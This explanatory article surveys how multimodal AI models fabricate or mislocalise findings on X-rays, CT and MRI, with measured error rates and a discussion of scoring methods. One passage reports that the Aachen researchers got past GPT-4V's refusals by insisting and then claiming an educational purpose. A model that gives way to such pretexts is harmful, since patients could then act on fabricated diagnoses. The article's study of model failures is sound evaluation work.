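# Hallucinated findings and wrong locations when multimodal AI models read medical images: measured rates and known causes

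## How a vision-language model reads a medical image, and how its errors are counted

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models, so anyone with an X-ray on their phone can upload it and ask what it shows. The reply tends to resemble a report by a radiologist, the doctor who interprets medical images. It lists findings, which are single observations about the image such as "fluid around the left lung", and often gives a diagnosis based on those findings.

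These replies sometimes include findings that are not visible in the image, or place real findings on the wrong side of the body or in the wrong organ. The companies advise against this use. OpenAI writes in its guide for programmers that its models are "not suitable for interpreting specialized medical images like CT scans" and have trouble with precise localisation. Anthropic writes in its *Vision* guide that Claude is "not designed to interpret complex diagnostic scans such as CTs or MRIs".

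### What the images show

In an X-ray image, or radiograph, bone appears white because it stops much of the beam, and air-filled lung appears dark because it lets most of the beam through. Everything along the beam's path overlaps in one plane. Angiography adds a contrast agent that makes the blood vessels stand out. CT also uses X-rays, but measures them from many angles and computes cross-sections, or slices. Every point in a slice has a value on the Hounsfield scale, where air is near −1,000 and water is 0. MRI records radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in a strong magnetic field. Its brightness values have no fixed scale, and the same tissue can be bright in one series of images and dark in the next. Ultrasound builds a picture from echoes, and the view depends on how the operator holds the probe. Radiologists call each of these techniques a modality.

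Radiologists view a frontal chest X-ray as if they were facing the patient, so the patient's left is on the viewer's right. CT and MRI cross-sections follow the same convention, with the viewer looking up from the patient's feet. A model that names sides as they appear in the image will therefore name the wrong side every time. The side on which something lies is called its laterality.

### From the hospital archive to the model

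Hospitals store medical images as DICOM files, each with a header containing patient details and acquisition settings. Converting a file to JPEG or PNG discards this header, according to *Automatic classification of medical image modality and anatomical location*. Commercial models accept only common image formats like these, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models don't receive any metadata that remains in the file. Unless the user states the type of scan, such as CT or MRI, and the body part, the model has to infer them from the pixels alone.

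The export also loses shades of grey. DICOM pixels have 12 to 16 bits, according to *ABRA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in radiology. That allows at least 4,096 shades, while an ordinary picture file has 256. For CT, the software usually applies a window, which spreads a chosen range of Hounsfield values over the 256 greys and turns everything below the range black and everything above it white (*A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* gives the formula). A typical window for the organs in the middle of the chest is centred at 40 with a width of 400, so it runs from −160 to 240. Healthy lung is far below that range, so the lungs come out black, and a faint haze in them can disappear before the image reaches the model.

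Developers can reduce this loss. MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model from Google, puts three different CT windows into the red, green and blue channels of one picture, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). Few people who upload a screenshot will do this. For radiographs, the effect of having fewer grey levels may be modest. In *WindowNet*, a test with a conventional chest X-ray classifier, it lowered the AUC (a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) from 0.772 to 0.759. Compression can add to the loss. *Quality-Gated CycleGAN with Frequency-Split Composition for Structure-Constrained Contrast-Like Enhancement* found that some of one hospital's display images had been produced by applying a single CT window and then lossy JPEG encoding.

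A CT scan can run to hundreds of slices, so someone has to choose which to show the model. *Revolution or risk?* (Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with image input, at University Hospital Aachen in Germany. Radiologists selected the one image per patient that showed the disease unequivocally and saved it at 512 × 512 pixels. Finding the right slice is a large part of reading a scan, so the radiologists had already done much of the task for the model. The department's next study, *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026), also used single images, because most of the models it compared accepted only one or a few.

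Those limits have since risen to 600 images per request for most Claude models and 1,500 for OpenAI's. Using more slices also requires a way to combine them. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) sent CT slices one at a time, about 48 per scan, and for yes/no questions used the highest probability of "yes" on any slice as the answer for the whole scan. Under that rule, if the model wrongly favours "yes" on a single slice, a healthy patient can be reported as having a finding.

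Software usually shrinks the image before the model processes it. MedGemma 1.5 works at 896 × 896 pixels, so a hairline fracture two pixels wide on a radiograph 3,000 pixels across becomes narrower than a single pixel. GPT-4o, at its more detailed setting, scales the shorter side down to 768 pixels. Newer commercial models keep more pixels. GPT-6 Astra reduces a 2,048 × 2,048 image to 1,600 × 1,600 at the "high" setting and leaves it at full size by default. Claude models from version 4.7 on accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long side, within a limit on total area.

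### From pixels to words

The next component, the vision encoder, cuts the picture into small squares called patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch shows in the context of its surroundings. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, whose design MedGemma 1.5 shares, uses patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which form a 64 × 64 grid and produce 4,096 vectors. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to reduce them to 256 visual tokens, the units in which the image enters the language model. If the picture covers 43 centimetres of the patient, the length of a standard chest detector, each token represents a square about 2.7 centimetres across, so a single token may have to represent both a small nodule and the rib beside it.

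Other designs compress less. Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, merges only four neighbouring vectors into each token, and also passes on vectors from three intermediate stages of the encoder to preserve fine detail (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025)). The first Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 × 448 pixels and used a fixed number of tokens, whereas its successors use more tokens for larger images (*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026)). Claude can use up to 4,784 tokens for one image, nearly nineteen times MedGemma's 256. Measurements on older models may therefore overstate how much detail current models lose, though a model can still fail to report a fracture that its tokens cover.

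A small network then projects the vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, so that image and text share one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token". The position of each patch is separate information, which Qwen3-VL supplies as a code for height and width. To identify the correct side, the model must retain this information and apply the mirror convention.

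The answer comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. If *v* stands for the visual tokens, *q* for the user's text and *w* for the tokens of the answer, the model computes

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid v,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t \mid v,q,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Each new token depends on the image, the question and everything the model has already written, but the formula does not require *v* to have much influence. Radiology reports are repetitive, so after "there is a small left-sided", the words "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) are likely on almost any chest X-ray. Researchers call this expectation from text alone the language prior. When the visual tokens are blurred or ambiguous, the prior can determine the next word, and the resulting sentence reads as fluently as a true one. Clinical context in the question, meaning the patient's age, sex and complaint, adds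 to the prior by making some findings probable before the image has any influence.

An early error also leads to later ones, because the words that follow have to fit it. Huppertz and colleagues showed GPT-4V a normal CT image of a healthy 30-year-old woman. The model identified it as a radiograph of a foot and diagnosed a bunion. When told that the image was a CT, the model identified it as a CT of a foot and reported a bony outgrowth.

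A reasoning model works by the same mechanism but writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Alibaba trains Qwen3-VL in "thinking" and "non-thinking" versions, and some other models let the user switch the steps on or off. In the simplest form of this design, the encoder processes the image once, and the extra steps are all text. The model can use them to check its first reading of the image or to build on a mistaken one. In one set of tests in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model instead answered each question with a single token, yes or no.

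### Names for the errors

"Hallucination" has no agreed meaning in medical imaging, so it is safer to name the errors separately. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* found contradictory definitions of the term.

A fabricated, or hallucinated, finding is one that the model reports but that is not visible in the image. Huppertz and colleagues divide these into possible fabrications, which that type of image could show, such as an enlarged heart reported on a chest X-ray of a normal one, and impossible fabrications, which it could not, such as a broken wrist reported on a chest X-ray. Impossible fabrications are probably less dangerous, because a reader who knows which part of the body the image shows will catch them without looking closely. Possible fabrications go unnoticed unless someone competent checks the image.

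In an omission, the reverse error, the model leaves out a visible finding. In a misidentification, it mistakes the modality or the body region, as with the bunion. Misidentification has become rare, at least on examination images. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, named modality and anatomy correctly in 99% to 100% of 198 questions, while accuracy on harder interpretation was as low as 68.2%.

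Mislocalisation means placing a structure or a real finding on the wrong side, in the wrong organ or in the wrong part of the image. It is the hardest error to count. Suppose the patient has fluid around the right lung and the model reports it on the left. *CRIMSON* (2026), a scoring method for AI-written reports, would match the two findings and record one location error. It rates the wrong lung as a significant error and a shift within the same lobe as negligible. A stricter scorer could record a fabrication on the left and an omission on the right. A scorer that checks only for the label "pleural effusion", without a side, would find no error.

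Some papers cover a wider range of errors. *ReXErr* (2024) describes six categories of report error, including wrong severity and false comparisons with an earlier image, and *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) uses eight. *EH-Benchmark* (Pan, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on eye images, counts every wrong answer to a multiple-choice question as a hallucination, including a wrong count of haemorrhages.

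### One set of readings, several rates

In a hypothetical test, a model reads 100 chest X-rays, 50 normal and 50 abnormal, and reports 200 findings in total. Forty of these findings are fabricated, and they appear in 30 readings, 20 of normal images and 10 of abnormal ones. In 15 other readings, all of abnormal images, the model fabricates nothing but misses a real finding.

| What the study counts | Calculation | "Hallucination rate" |
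|---|---|---|
| Fabricated findings among all reported findings | 40 / 200 | 20% |
| Readings with at least one fabrication | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Readings with a fabrication or an omission | 45 / 100 | 45% |

All three figures are correct. A fourth study might ask the model about a checklist of twelve findings for every image, divide the same 40 errors by the 1,200 answers, and report a rate of about 3%.

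The rates also depend on the share of normal images in the set. This model fabricates on 40% of normal images and 20% of abnormal ones. With 90 normal images and 10 abnormal, the second rate in the table rises from 30% to 38%, and the third falls to 41%. With 10 normal and 90 abnormal, the second rate falls to 22% and the third rises to 49%. The third rate moves the other way because the model can miss a finding only on an abnormal image. A hospital can learn little from a published rate about how the model will do in a clinic where most X-rays are normal, unless it knows the mix of images behind that rate.

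Published studies differ in these ways. Huppertz and colleagues counted each fabrication, finding 258 across 412 responses, and one response could contain several. In the follow-up, von der Stück and colleagues recorded only whether a reading contained at least one fabrication or misidentification, and they counted the few refusals as misidentifications. Wang and Li's main rate includes omissions. It also depends heavily on the question. GPT-5.1 erred in 29.8% of answers when asked about one named finding, and in 96.5% when asked for a list of possible diagnoses. In *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) quote a figure of 8% to 15% for current systems. They say it comes from a mixture of such methods, so it does not contradict rates several times higher.

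### Who decides what is in the image

Every rate also needs a reference standard, a record of what the image shows. The most trusted is the consensus of radiologists. In the first Aachen study, four radiologists combined their own reading with the original report, other clinical results and follow-up scans, and dropped any case in which these disagreed. This left clear-cut cases, on which a model should do better than in ordinary practice.

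Radiologists also disagree with each other. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in reports and had four radiologists mark the errors they found. The radiologists' error counts had a rank correlation of about 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations they marked to be insignificant. Even when experts agree fairly well that a finding is false, it may remain unclear whether the error would have harmed anyone.

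Large studies cannot afford this, so most take their labels from the reports that radiologists wrote at the time. A program such as CheXpert searches each report and marks a finding as present, absent, uncertain or unmentioned. A radiologist who does not mention a slightly enlarged heart may have seen none, or may have considered it already known. If the study counts unmentioned findings as absent, a model that correctly reports the enlarged heart is counted as having fabricated it. Dropping the unmentioned cases leaves little data. When Yu and colleagues did this for MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR, a large American collection of chest X-rays, the number of judgments fell from 18,547 to 3,912. The remaining cases were also unbalanced. For one of the six findings, 97% of the scored images were positive, so a model that always answered yes would have appeared highly accurate. Yu and colleagues describe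 their results as agreement with the hospital's labels, which is more accurate than calling them correctness.

The MedGemma 1.5 report suggests how much the handling of missing and uncertain labels can affect a score. On one MIMIC-CXR test set, which used radiologist-reviewed labels and excluded missing and uncertain ones, the model's F1 score was 89.5. F1 combines the share of actual findings a model catches with the share of its reported findings that are correct. On another set, which counted missing and uncertain labels as negative, the model scored 41.5. Gemini 3 Pro's score also fell, from 85.0 to 39.4, which suggests that the gap comes more from the tests than from any one model. The two sets contain different images, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

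The cheapest reference is an AI judge, a second language model that compares the answer with the report or the labels and lists the errors. Wang and Li checked their judge against human annotators on 210 answers and report an F1 of 0.907. However, the judge flagged 34 of the 38 answers in which the humans found no hallucination. Because most of the answers were faulty, a judge that flags nearly everything will still get a high F1. Its chance-corrected agreement with the annotators was poor (0.15, where 1 is perfect). Wang and Li attribute this to the small number of clean answers, which is partly right, but a false alarm on nine clean answers in ten is a fault however many clean answers there are. The annotators were also two of the study's co-authors, trained in clinical informatics and not in radiology. For their main rates, Wang and Li rely on a simpler program that matches keywords against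 the CheXpert labels. It agreed much better with the same annotators, at 0.87, but it cannot detect when a finding is on the wrong side.

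## GPT-4V on emergency and hospital images

OpenAI released GPT-4V to the public in September 2023, and within weeks radiologists were testing it on images from their own hospitals. Newer models have long since replaced it, so its error rates can't be used to judge how ChatGPT reads X-rays today, but they are a baseline for later results. The early tests also show that results depend strongly on which images researchers choose and how they word the question.

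### One week in an emergency department

*Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis* (Brin, Sorin and colleagues, 2024) used 230 images from the emergency department of Sheba Medical Center in Israel, all from the first week of October 2023. A senior radiologist and a second-year trainee reviewed that week's examinations and chose cases that a first-year trainee should be able to diagnose, such as fluid around the lung, bleeding in the brain or uncomplicated appendicitis. They left out every case in which the original report was uncertain. The abstract describes the images as "consecutively collected", but they were hand-picked and easy to diagnose.

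The 230 images, 111 of them normal, were 103 CT images (head, spine, and abdomen and pelvis), 74 ultrasound images (kidneys, testicles and upper right abdomen) and 53 chest X-rays. GPT-4V received each image without clinical context. The prompt told it to "identify the condition and describe key findings in the image" and to fill in three fields: modality, anatomical region and pathology. For pathology, the prompt offered "normal" as an answer if the image showed no disease. Asking for "the condition" implies that there is one, which conflicts with that option. The researchers tried no other wording, so the number of false alarms this one caused is unknown.

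GPT-4V sometimes replied "unknown" or declined to interpret the image. Brin and colleagues excluded these answers from the totals, removing 9 on modality, 13 on region and 14 on pathology. Declining is reasonable when the model can't read an image, so one could argue for including these answers, but that would only lower the share of images with a hallucination from 46.8% to 43.9%.

GPT-4V identified the modality correctly in all 221 answers that gave one, and the body region in 189 of 217 (87.1%). It got the pathology right in 76 of 216 (35.2%), counting normal images it called normal as correct. A program that answered "normal" every time would have scored 48.6% on the same images.

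| Result | X-ray | CT | Ultrasound | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body region correct | 52/52 | 98/101 | 39/64 | 189/217 (87.1%) |
| Abnormal image, pathology correct | 17/29 | 19/53 | 5/29 | 41/111 (36.9%) |
| Abnormal image, false pathology | 5/29 | 24/53 | 11/29 | 40/111 (36.0%) |
| Abnormal image called normal | 7/29 | 10/53 | 1/29 | 18/111 (16.2%) |
| Normal image called normal | 17/22 | 17/46 | 1/37 | 35/105 (33.3%) |
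| Normal image, false pathology | 5/22 | 27/46 | 29/37 | 61/105 (58.1%) |

Brin and colleagues use "hallucination" for a reading that names a pathology the image does not show. They counted 101 hallucinations in 216 readings, and the rate was higher on normal images than on abnormal ones. X-rays had the lowest rate, at 19.6%, compared with 51.5% for CT and 60.6% for ultrasound. The X-ray rate may be lower partly because every X-ray showed a chest, while the CT images covered three parts of the body.

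On ultrasound, GPT-4V often failed to identify the organ. It recognised the testicles in 1 of 15 images, and it classified only 1 of 37 normal ultrasound images as normal. A single ultrasound frame contains few landmarks. A radiologist holding the probe already knows where it is, but GPT-4V had only the frame.

The count of 101 hallucinations is probably too low. When shown an ultrasound image of a right kidney swollen with urine, GPT-4V gave the region as the pelvis and the pathology as gallstones, but the researchers classed this as a wrong region instead of a hallucination. Twelve abnormal images fell into that class, and the table implies that all twelve were ultrasound. Another nine normal images, seven of them ultrasound, are counted neither as "normal" nor as hallucinations, and the paper does not explain why. If GPT-4V named a false pathology in all 21 images, the hallucination rate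 would be 56.5%.

The number of omissions is also an undercount, because each wrong reading got only one label. On a CT image with gallstones, GPT-4V missed the stones and reported a torn spleen with bleeding into the abdomen. This was labeled a hallucination, though it was also an omission. GPT-4V failed to name the real pathology in 70 of 111 abnormal images, but only 18 of those 70 were labeled omissions.

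### The preprint and the published version

The published paper grew out of a smaller test, described in a November 2023 preprint by Brin, Sorin and colleagues, *Assessing GPT-4 Multimodal Performance in Radiological Image Analysis*. The test used 52 images, the ordinary ChatGPT web page and a prompt that did not mention "normal" as a possible answer. The preprint reports hallucinations in 19 of the 52 images (36.5%). The published study's rate was higher, at 46.8%, but the preprint put nine more cases in a separate class for pathologies that GPT-4V "identifies differently". Normal images also made up only 31% of the preprint's set, against 48% in the published study, which found most of its hallucinations in normal images.

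The preprint's 30.5% accuracy covers abnormal images only, so the comparable figure in the published version is 36.9%, not the headline 35.2%. The preprint had 36 abnormal images, so a gap of about six points could easily be chance.

The two versions differ most on ultrasound. In the preprint, GPT-4V got the region wrong in all 16 ultrasound images, and six times it mistook normal testicular structures for kidney or liver disease. In the published version, it got the region right in 39 of 64. Testicular images made up half of the preprint's ultrasound set and about a quarter of the published one, but this explains only part of the change. GPT-4V also got the region wrong in all eight of the preprint's kidney and liver images, but got it right in 38 of the 49 non-testicular images in the published set. The later prompt asked specifically for the body region, which may have helped.

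### Wrong descriptions in correct answers

The 35.2% that Brin and colleagues scored as correct includes ten X-rays and two CT images in which GPT-4V named the right pathology but described its meaning or location wrongly. In the example they print, a chest X-ray shows cloudy areas in both lungs, worse on the left. GPT-4V placed them only in the right lung. It also reported that the heart and the structures around it had shifted to the left, which the image does not show, and that the right lung had lost volume. These two findings are inconsistent, because a shrunken lung normally pulls the heart towards it. Brin and colleagues still scored the reading as correct because it named cloudy areas and listed reasonable causes.

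Normal images have no pathology to misdescribe, so the ten X-rays presumably come from the 17 abnormal ones that the researchers scored as correct. If so, GPT-4V named and described the pathology correctly in only seven of 29 abnormal chest X-rays, on the modality it handled best. On CT, two of 19 correct answers had such errors. The paper does not separate errors of location from errors of meaning, so ten is an upper limit for mislocalisation on these X-rays. None of these twelve readings is among the 101 hallucinations, although at least one contains a fabricated finding.

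GPT-4V can choose the right answer after badly misreading an image, so a study that scores only final answers can miss such errors. *Vision-based ChatGPT Shows Deficits Interpreting Radiologic Images* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test on old examination questions for American radiology trainees. GPT-4V answered 81.5% of the text-only questions correctly and 47.8% of those with an image. On one image question, it missed an obvious mass in the left adrenal gland and described a liver lesion that did not exist, but still chose the right answer. Chad Klochko, the radiologist whose team ran the test, spoke of "correct diagnoses based on incorrect image interpretations".

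### The same rates on 1,000 images

Half of the Sheba images were abnormal. In many clinics the share is far lower, so an image that the model flags as abnormal is less likely to be abnormal. Suppose GPT-4V reads 1,000 images, of which 100 are abnormal, and makes errors at the rates that Brin and colleagues measured.

| GPT-4V's answer | 100 abnormal images | 900 normal images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
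| The right pathology | 37 | 0 | 37 |
| A false pathology | 36 | 523 | 559 |
| "Normal" | 16 | 300 | 316 |
| Wrong region, or unexplained | 11 | 77 | 88 |

GPT-4V names a pathology in 596 images and names the right one in 37, or about one in sixteen. These answers are also little use as a warning that something is wrong, because only 73 of the 596 images (12%) are abnormal, compared with 10% of all images. The answer "normal" is slightly more informative, since it is right in 300 of 316 cases (95%), while 90% of all images are normal.

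The result is better for chest X-rays alone. At the X-ray rates, GPT-4V would name 59 pathologies correctly and 222 wrongly, so about one in five would be right. But the 23% false-alarm rate used in this estimate comes from only 22 normal X-rays, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 43%.

### Reading with and without the patient's story

In the first study from Aachen, Huppertz and colleagues tested how much clinical context helps GPT-4V, a question Brin and colleagues had set aside. Between October 2023 and January 2024, GPT-4V read each of 206 images twice (60 X-rays, 60 CT images, 60 MRI images and 26 angiograms). The first time, it received only the image and the question "What is the most likely diagnosis?". The second time, the prompt also gave the modality and the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

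| Modality | Correct, image only | Correct, with context |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 10/60 | 15/60 |
| CT | 2/60 | 17/60 |
| MRI | 2/60 | 12/60 |
| Angiography | 3/26 | 16/26 |
| All | 17/206 (8.3%) | 60/206 (29.1%) |

The second figure rose to 63.6% when the researchers also accepted a correct diagnosis from GPT-4V's list of alternatives. Huppertz and colleagues point to a similar effect in *Step into the era of large multimodal models* (Zhu, Mou and colleagues, 2024), where accuracy on examination-style questions dropped from 77% to 20% without the patient's history.

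Accuracy more than tripled with context, but the number of fabricated findings fell only from 142 to 116. It would probably have fallen much further if GPT-4V had been seeing the images better. Errors about the modality or body region dropped sharply, from 56 to 9, but this is less impressive because the second prompt stated the modality, and a complaint such as shoulder pain indicates the body region. Over both rounds, GPT-4V named the wrong region 43 times and the wrong modality 22 times.

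The radiologists classed 225 of the 258 fabrications as possible and 33 as impossible. The findings GPT-4V cited were plausible grounds for its diagnosis in 92.7% of cases, but only 39% of the findings it described were visible in the image. It almost always rated its confidence between 4 and 8 on a scale of 0 to 10, and even at 8 it was wrong more than half the time.

The researchers then tested whether the image affected GPT-4V's answers. They took 47 cases that GPT-4V had got wrong from the image alone but right when it also had the patient details. They replaced each image with a normal one taken with the same acquisition settings and left the patient details unchanged. GPT-4V recognised 4 of the 47 replacement images as normal and got the other 43 wrong.

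This is strong evidence that the correct diagnoses had not depended much on the image, though the figure of 4 in 47 may partly have other causes. Even at Sheba, where GPT-4V had no patient details to mislead it, it called only a third of the normal images normal. The prompt also called for a diagnosis and did not offer "normal" as an option. And the paper is unclear on whether the normal image was shown in a new conversation. It describes a new session for every image, but also lists the normal image as a fifth prompt after four about the abnormal one. If all five prompts were in one conversation, GPT-4V could see its earlier diagnosis when it was shown the normal image.

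Adding the patient's details also led GPT-4V to wrong answers in five cases it had read correctly from the image alone. In one, it correctly identified a dislocated shoulder on an X-ray. When given the information that the patient was a 58-year-old man with shoulder pain, it changed its answer to a pinched tendon, a common cause of shoulder pain at that age. Separate experiments have examined why text outweighs the image in this way.

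Unlike the Sheba team, the Aachen team pressed GPT-4V for a diagnosis when it refused to give one. It refused at first in 116 of 412 readings, including 89 in which it had only the image. The researchers insisted, and if that failed, they told it that the question had an educational purpose, until it gave a diagnosis in every case. Some of the fabrications must therefore come from readings it had first refused, but the paper does not report how many. A patient would see about as many fabrications as the study did if they persisted after a refusal, and fewer if they accepted it.

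Radiologists at Sheba, like those at Aachen, picked a single clear image for each case, which probably inflated the model's results. But GPT-4V could not scroll through the whole scan or compare it with earlier ones, as a radiologist can. Each study also tested a changing product at one point in time. When the Aachen team repeated 20 of its readings, 19 had the same outcome after 30 days, but only 14 after 90 days.

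### A larger test in Regensburg

Strotzer, Nieberle and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Foundation Models in Radiology?*, tested GPT-4V on 515 X-ray, CT and MRI images in February and March 2024. It named the body region correctly in 511. Brin and colleagues had found nearly the same accuracy on X-ray and CT, which suggests that the region errors in their study came mostly from ultrasound images. The 43 wrong regions at Aachen are harder to explain. The Aachen researchers did not ask for the region in their prompt, so GPT-4V may have produced a diagnosis without first identifying what the image showed.

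False alarms were even more common than at Sheba. When GPT-4V wrote a free-form report, it described an abnormality on 147 of 170 normal images. In a second test, the researchers asked whether a particular disease was present. GPT-4V reported bleeding on all 25 images with a brain haemorrhage, but also on 23 of the 25 without one. Four radiologists and a first-year doctor from another specialty did the same tasks, and together they correctly ruled out the disease in question on 97.2% of the images without it.

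In the free reports, GPT-4V recognised 45 of 50 brain tumours on MRI but none of 33 cases of pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung. A tumour often appears as a large bright mass, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be a very thin line.

### Bleeding on head CT

GPT-4o followed GPT-4V in May 2024. In *Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage from Computed Tomography Images* (2025), Koyun, Cevval and colleagues gave GPT-4o five neighbouring CT slices from each of 240 patients at a Turkish hospital. Half of the patients had bleeding in or around the brain. GPT-4o detected the bleeding in 95 of these 120 patients and wrongly reported bleeding in 51 of the 120 who had none.

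GPT-4o was much worse at locating the blood. The patients had 150 separate haemorrhages, and it gave a fully correct location, meaning both the side and the part of the brain, for 11. Excluding the 28 haemorrhages in patients whose bleeding it had missed altogether, that is 11 of 122, or 9%. The paper does not report how often it got only the side right. The radiologists had checked before every upload that the images were not flipped or rotated, and the prompt asked for the patient's right or left, so a mirrored file can't be the cause of the errors.

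GPT-4o also described the bleeding as fresh in every patient where it detected any, although 30% of the haemorrhages were at least partly old. Fresh blood is bright on CT, while older blood fades until it resembles brain tissue or fluid. *Using Natural Language Processing (GPT-4) for Computed Tomography Image Analysis* found a similar weakness when GPT-4 marked the bleeding on 208 head CT images. On average, its markings covered 86.9% of a haemorrhage inside the brain tissue, but only 37.3% of an old one beneath the skull.

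Two weeks later, Koyun and colleagues uploaded the same slices with the same prompt, and GPT-4o changed its answer for 60 of the 240 patients (25%). Overall accuracy rose from 68.3% to 73.3%. Chance is a simpler explanation for the rise than the researchers' suggestion that the model may have adapted, since among the healthy patients 20 false alarms disappeared and 17 new ones appeared.

Wu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Where Are We Now?*, tested models on single slices from a public collection, 200 with bleeding and 200 without. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate was 42.5%, the same as in the Turkish study. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 60%, and xAI's Grok-2 25%. A medical student reading the same slices had a false-alarm rate of 5.5% but missed more than half of the haemorrhages, more than any of the models, so single slices are evidently hard for beginners too. Overall accuracy was fairly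 similar, at 68.5% for the student and 59% to 62% for the models.

*Diagnostic Role of ChatGPT in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* reports a much better result than these, with ChatGPT detecting 89.9% of haemorrhages and correctly classifying 84.8% of healthy scans. The paper describes this as similar to Koyun and colleagues' findings, but its false-alarm rate of 15% is about a third of theirs. The study used a different prompt, and differences in the choice of scans could matter as much.

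### Fractures

GPT-4o had some of its best results on broken bones. Phua and Tan (2025), in *Flexing ChatGPT-4o’s Diagnostic Muscle*, tested it on elbow X-rays of 200 children in Singapore, half of whom had a fracture. It correctly judged whether there was a fracture in 169 of the children. In most of its 18 false alarms, it mistook growth plates for fractures, as inexperienced doctors also do. Growth plates are strips of cartilage in a child's bones that look like dark gaps on an X-ray.

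GPT-4o named the right site for 68 of the 87 fractures it detected (78%). But 71% of the injured children had broken the upper arm bone just above the elbow, so a model that always named that site would have done nearly as well. Phua and Tan also asked GPT-4o to circle the fracture. It drew a circle every time, always in the wrong place. The researchers left the circles out of their location score, but the circles are arguably better evidence, because naming the most common injury isn't enough to place a circle correctly.

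*Comparison of GPT-4 omni and physicians for accurate evaluation* (Ağaçkiran and Ağaçkiran, 2026) tested GPT-4o and three groups of ten doctors on ten trauma cases with short histories. GPT-4o scored 74%, trainees in emergency medicine 76%, emergency specialists 84% and orthopaedic surgeons 86%. GPT-4o answered the same ten cases ten times each, so its score depends on very few images. For example, it failed every time on a dislocated wrist. The cases also came from a public teaching website, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training.

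The largest emergency test used a newer model, and its cases were not chosen for being easy. Erginoğlu, Ülgen and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Model for Fracture Detection in Emergency Orthopedic Trauma*, ran ChatGPT-5 on the X-rays of 1,136 patients whom the emergency department of a hospital in Ankara had referred to orthopaedics in the first half of 2025. The prompt named the body part and allowed the answer "uncertain", which ChatGPT-5 used only 16 times. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 33.2%, but its counts of 808 correct readings in total and 184 missed fractures among 568 negative readings imply a rate nearer 27%.

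The balance between missed fractures and false alarms varied by body part. On ankles, all 56 of ChatGPT-5's disagreements with the surgeons were fractures it had missed. Over the whole study, 17.4% of the missed fractures needed surgery, including broken hips. A hospital would not catch the missed ones by trusting the model less when it reports a fracture.

### From false alarms to missed disease

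In the Regensburg yes/no test, GPT-4V wrongly reported a pneumothorax on 12 of 25 images without one. *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs* tested the newer model on 380 children's X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax, and found false alarms on only 2% to 4% of the images without one. But ChatGPT-5 missed about two in five cases, including around four in five of the small ones by one common definition of size. When it detected a pneumothorax, it named the correct side more than 96% of the time.

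| Test | Model | Question | False alarms on images without the disease | Disease missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin and colleagues | GPT-4V | What is the condition? | 58.1% | 63.1% |
| Strotzer and colleagues | GPT-4V | Free report | 86.5% | 10% to 100%, by disease |
| Strotzer and colleagues | GPT-4V | Is this disease present? | 67.7% | 0% to 44%, by disease |
| Koyun and colleagues | GPT-4o | Is there bleeding? | 42.5% | 20.8% |
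| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Is there bleeding? | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Phua and Tan | GPT-4o | Is there a fracture? | 18% | 13% |
| Erginoğlu and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | Is there a fracture? | 33.2% | 23.1% |
| *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5* | ChatGPT-5 | Is there a pneumothorax? | 2% to 4% | 39% to 43% |

The false-alarm column does not by itself show steady progress from GPT-4V to ChatGPT-5, because the question changed along with the model, and models make more errors on open questions than on questions about one finding. When von der Stück and colleagues in Aachen put their open question to GPT-4o, they found a fabrication or misidentification in 262 of 360 readings, though the same model had raised false alarms on only 18% of children's elbows.

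## How often later models report findings that are not there

GPT-4o's 262 faulty readings were the second-best result of the seven systems in that Aachen study. Later tests cover newer models, normal images and models built for radiology, but they count errors too differently for their headline rates to be compared directly.

### Seven systems on the same images

Von der Stück and colleagues tested the systems on 60 X-ray, 60 CT and 60 MRI images between December 2024 and March 2025. As in the first Aachen study, each system read every image once without clinical context and once with it, for a total of 2,520 readings. Two radiologists checked each reading for fabrications and misidentifications.

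| System | Correct diagnosis | Hallucination, image only | Hallucination, with context | Hallucination, all readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 29.2% | 60.0% | 43.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 84.4% | 61.1% | 72.8% |
| LLaVA-Med | 10.6% | 82.2% | 65.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.4% | 83.9% | 72.8% | 78.3% |
| Google Vision AI | 15.8% | 86.7% | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 8.1% | 86.1% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
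| Perplexity AI | 14.7% | 86.7% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| All | 17.3% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 74.4% |

The paper also prints the overall image-only rate as 83.5%, but its own count, 1,026 of 1,260, is 81.4%.

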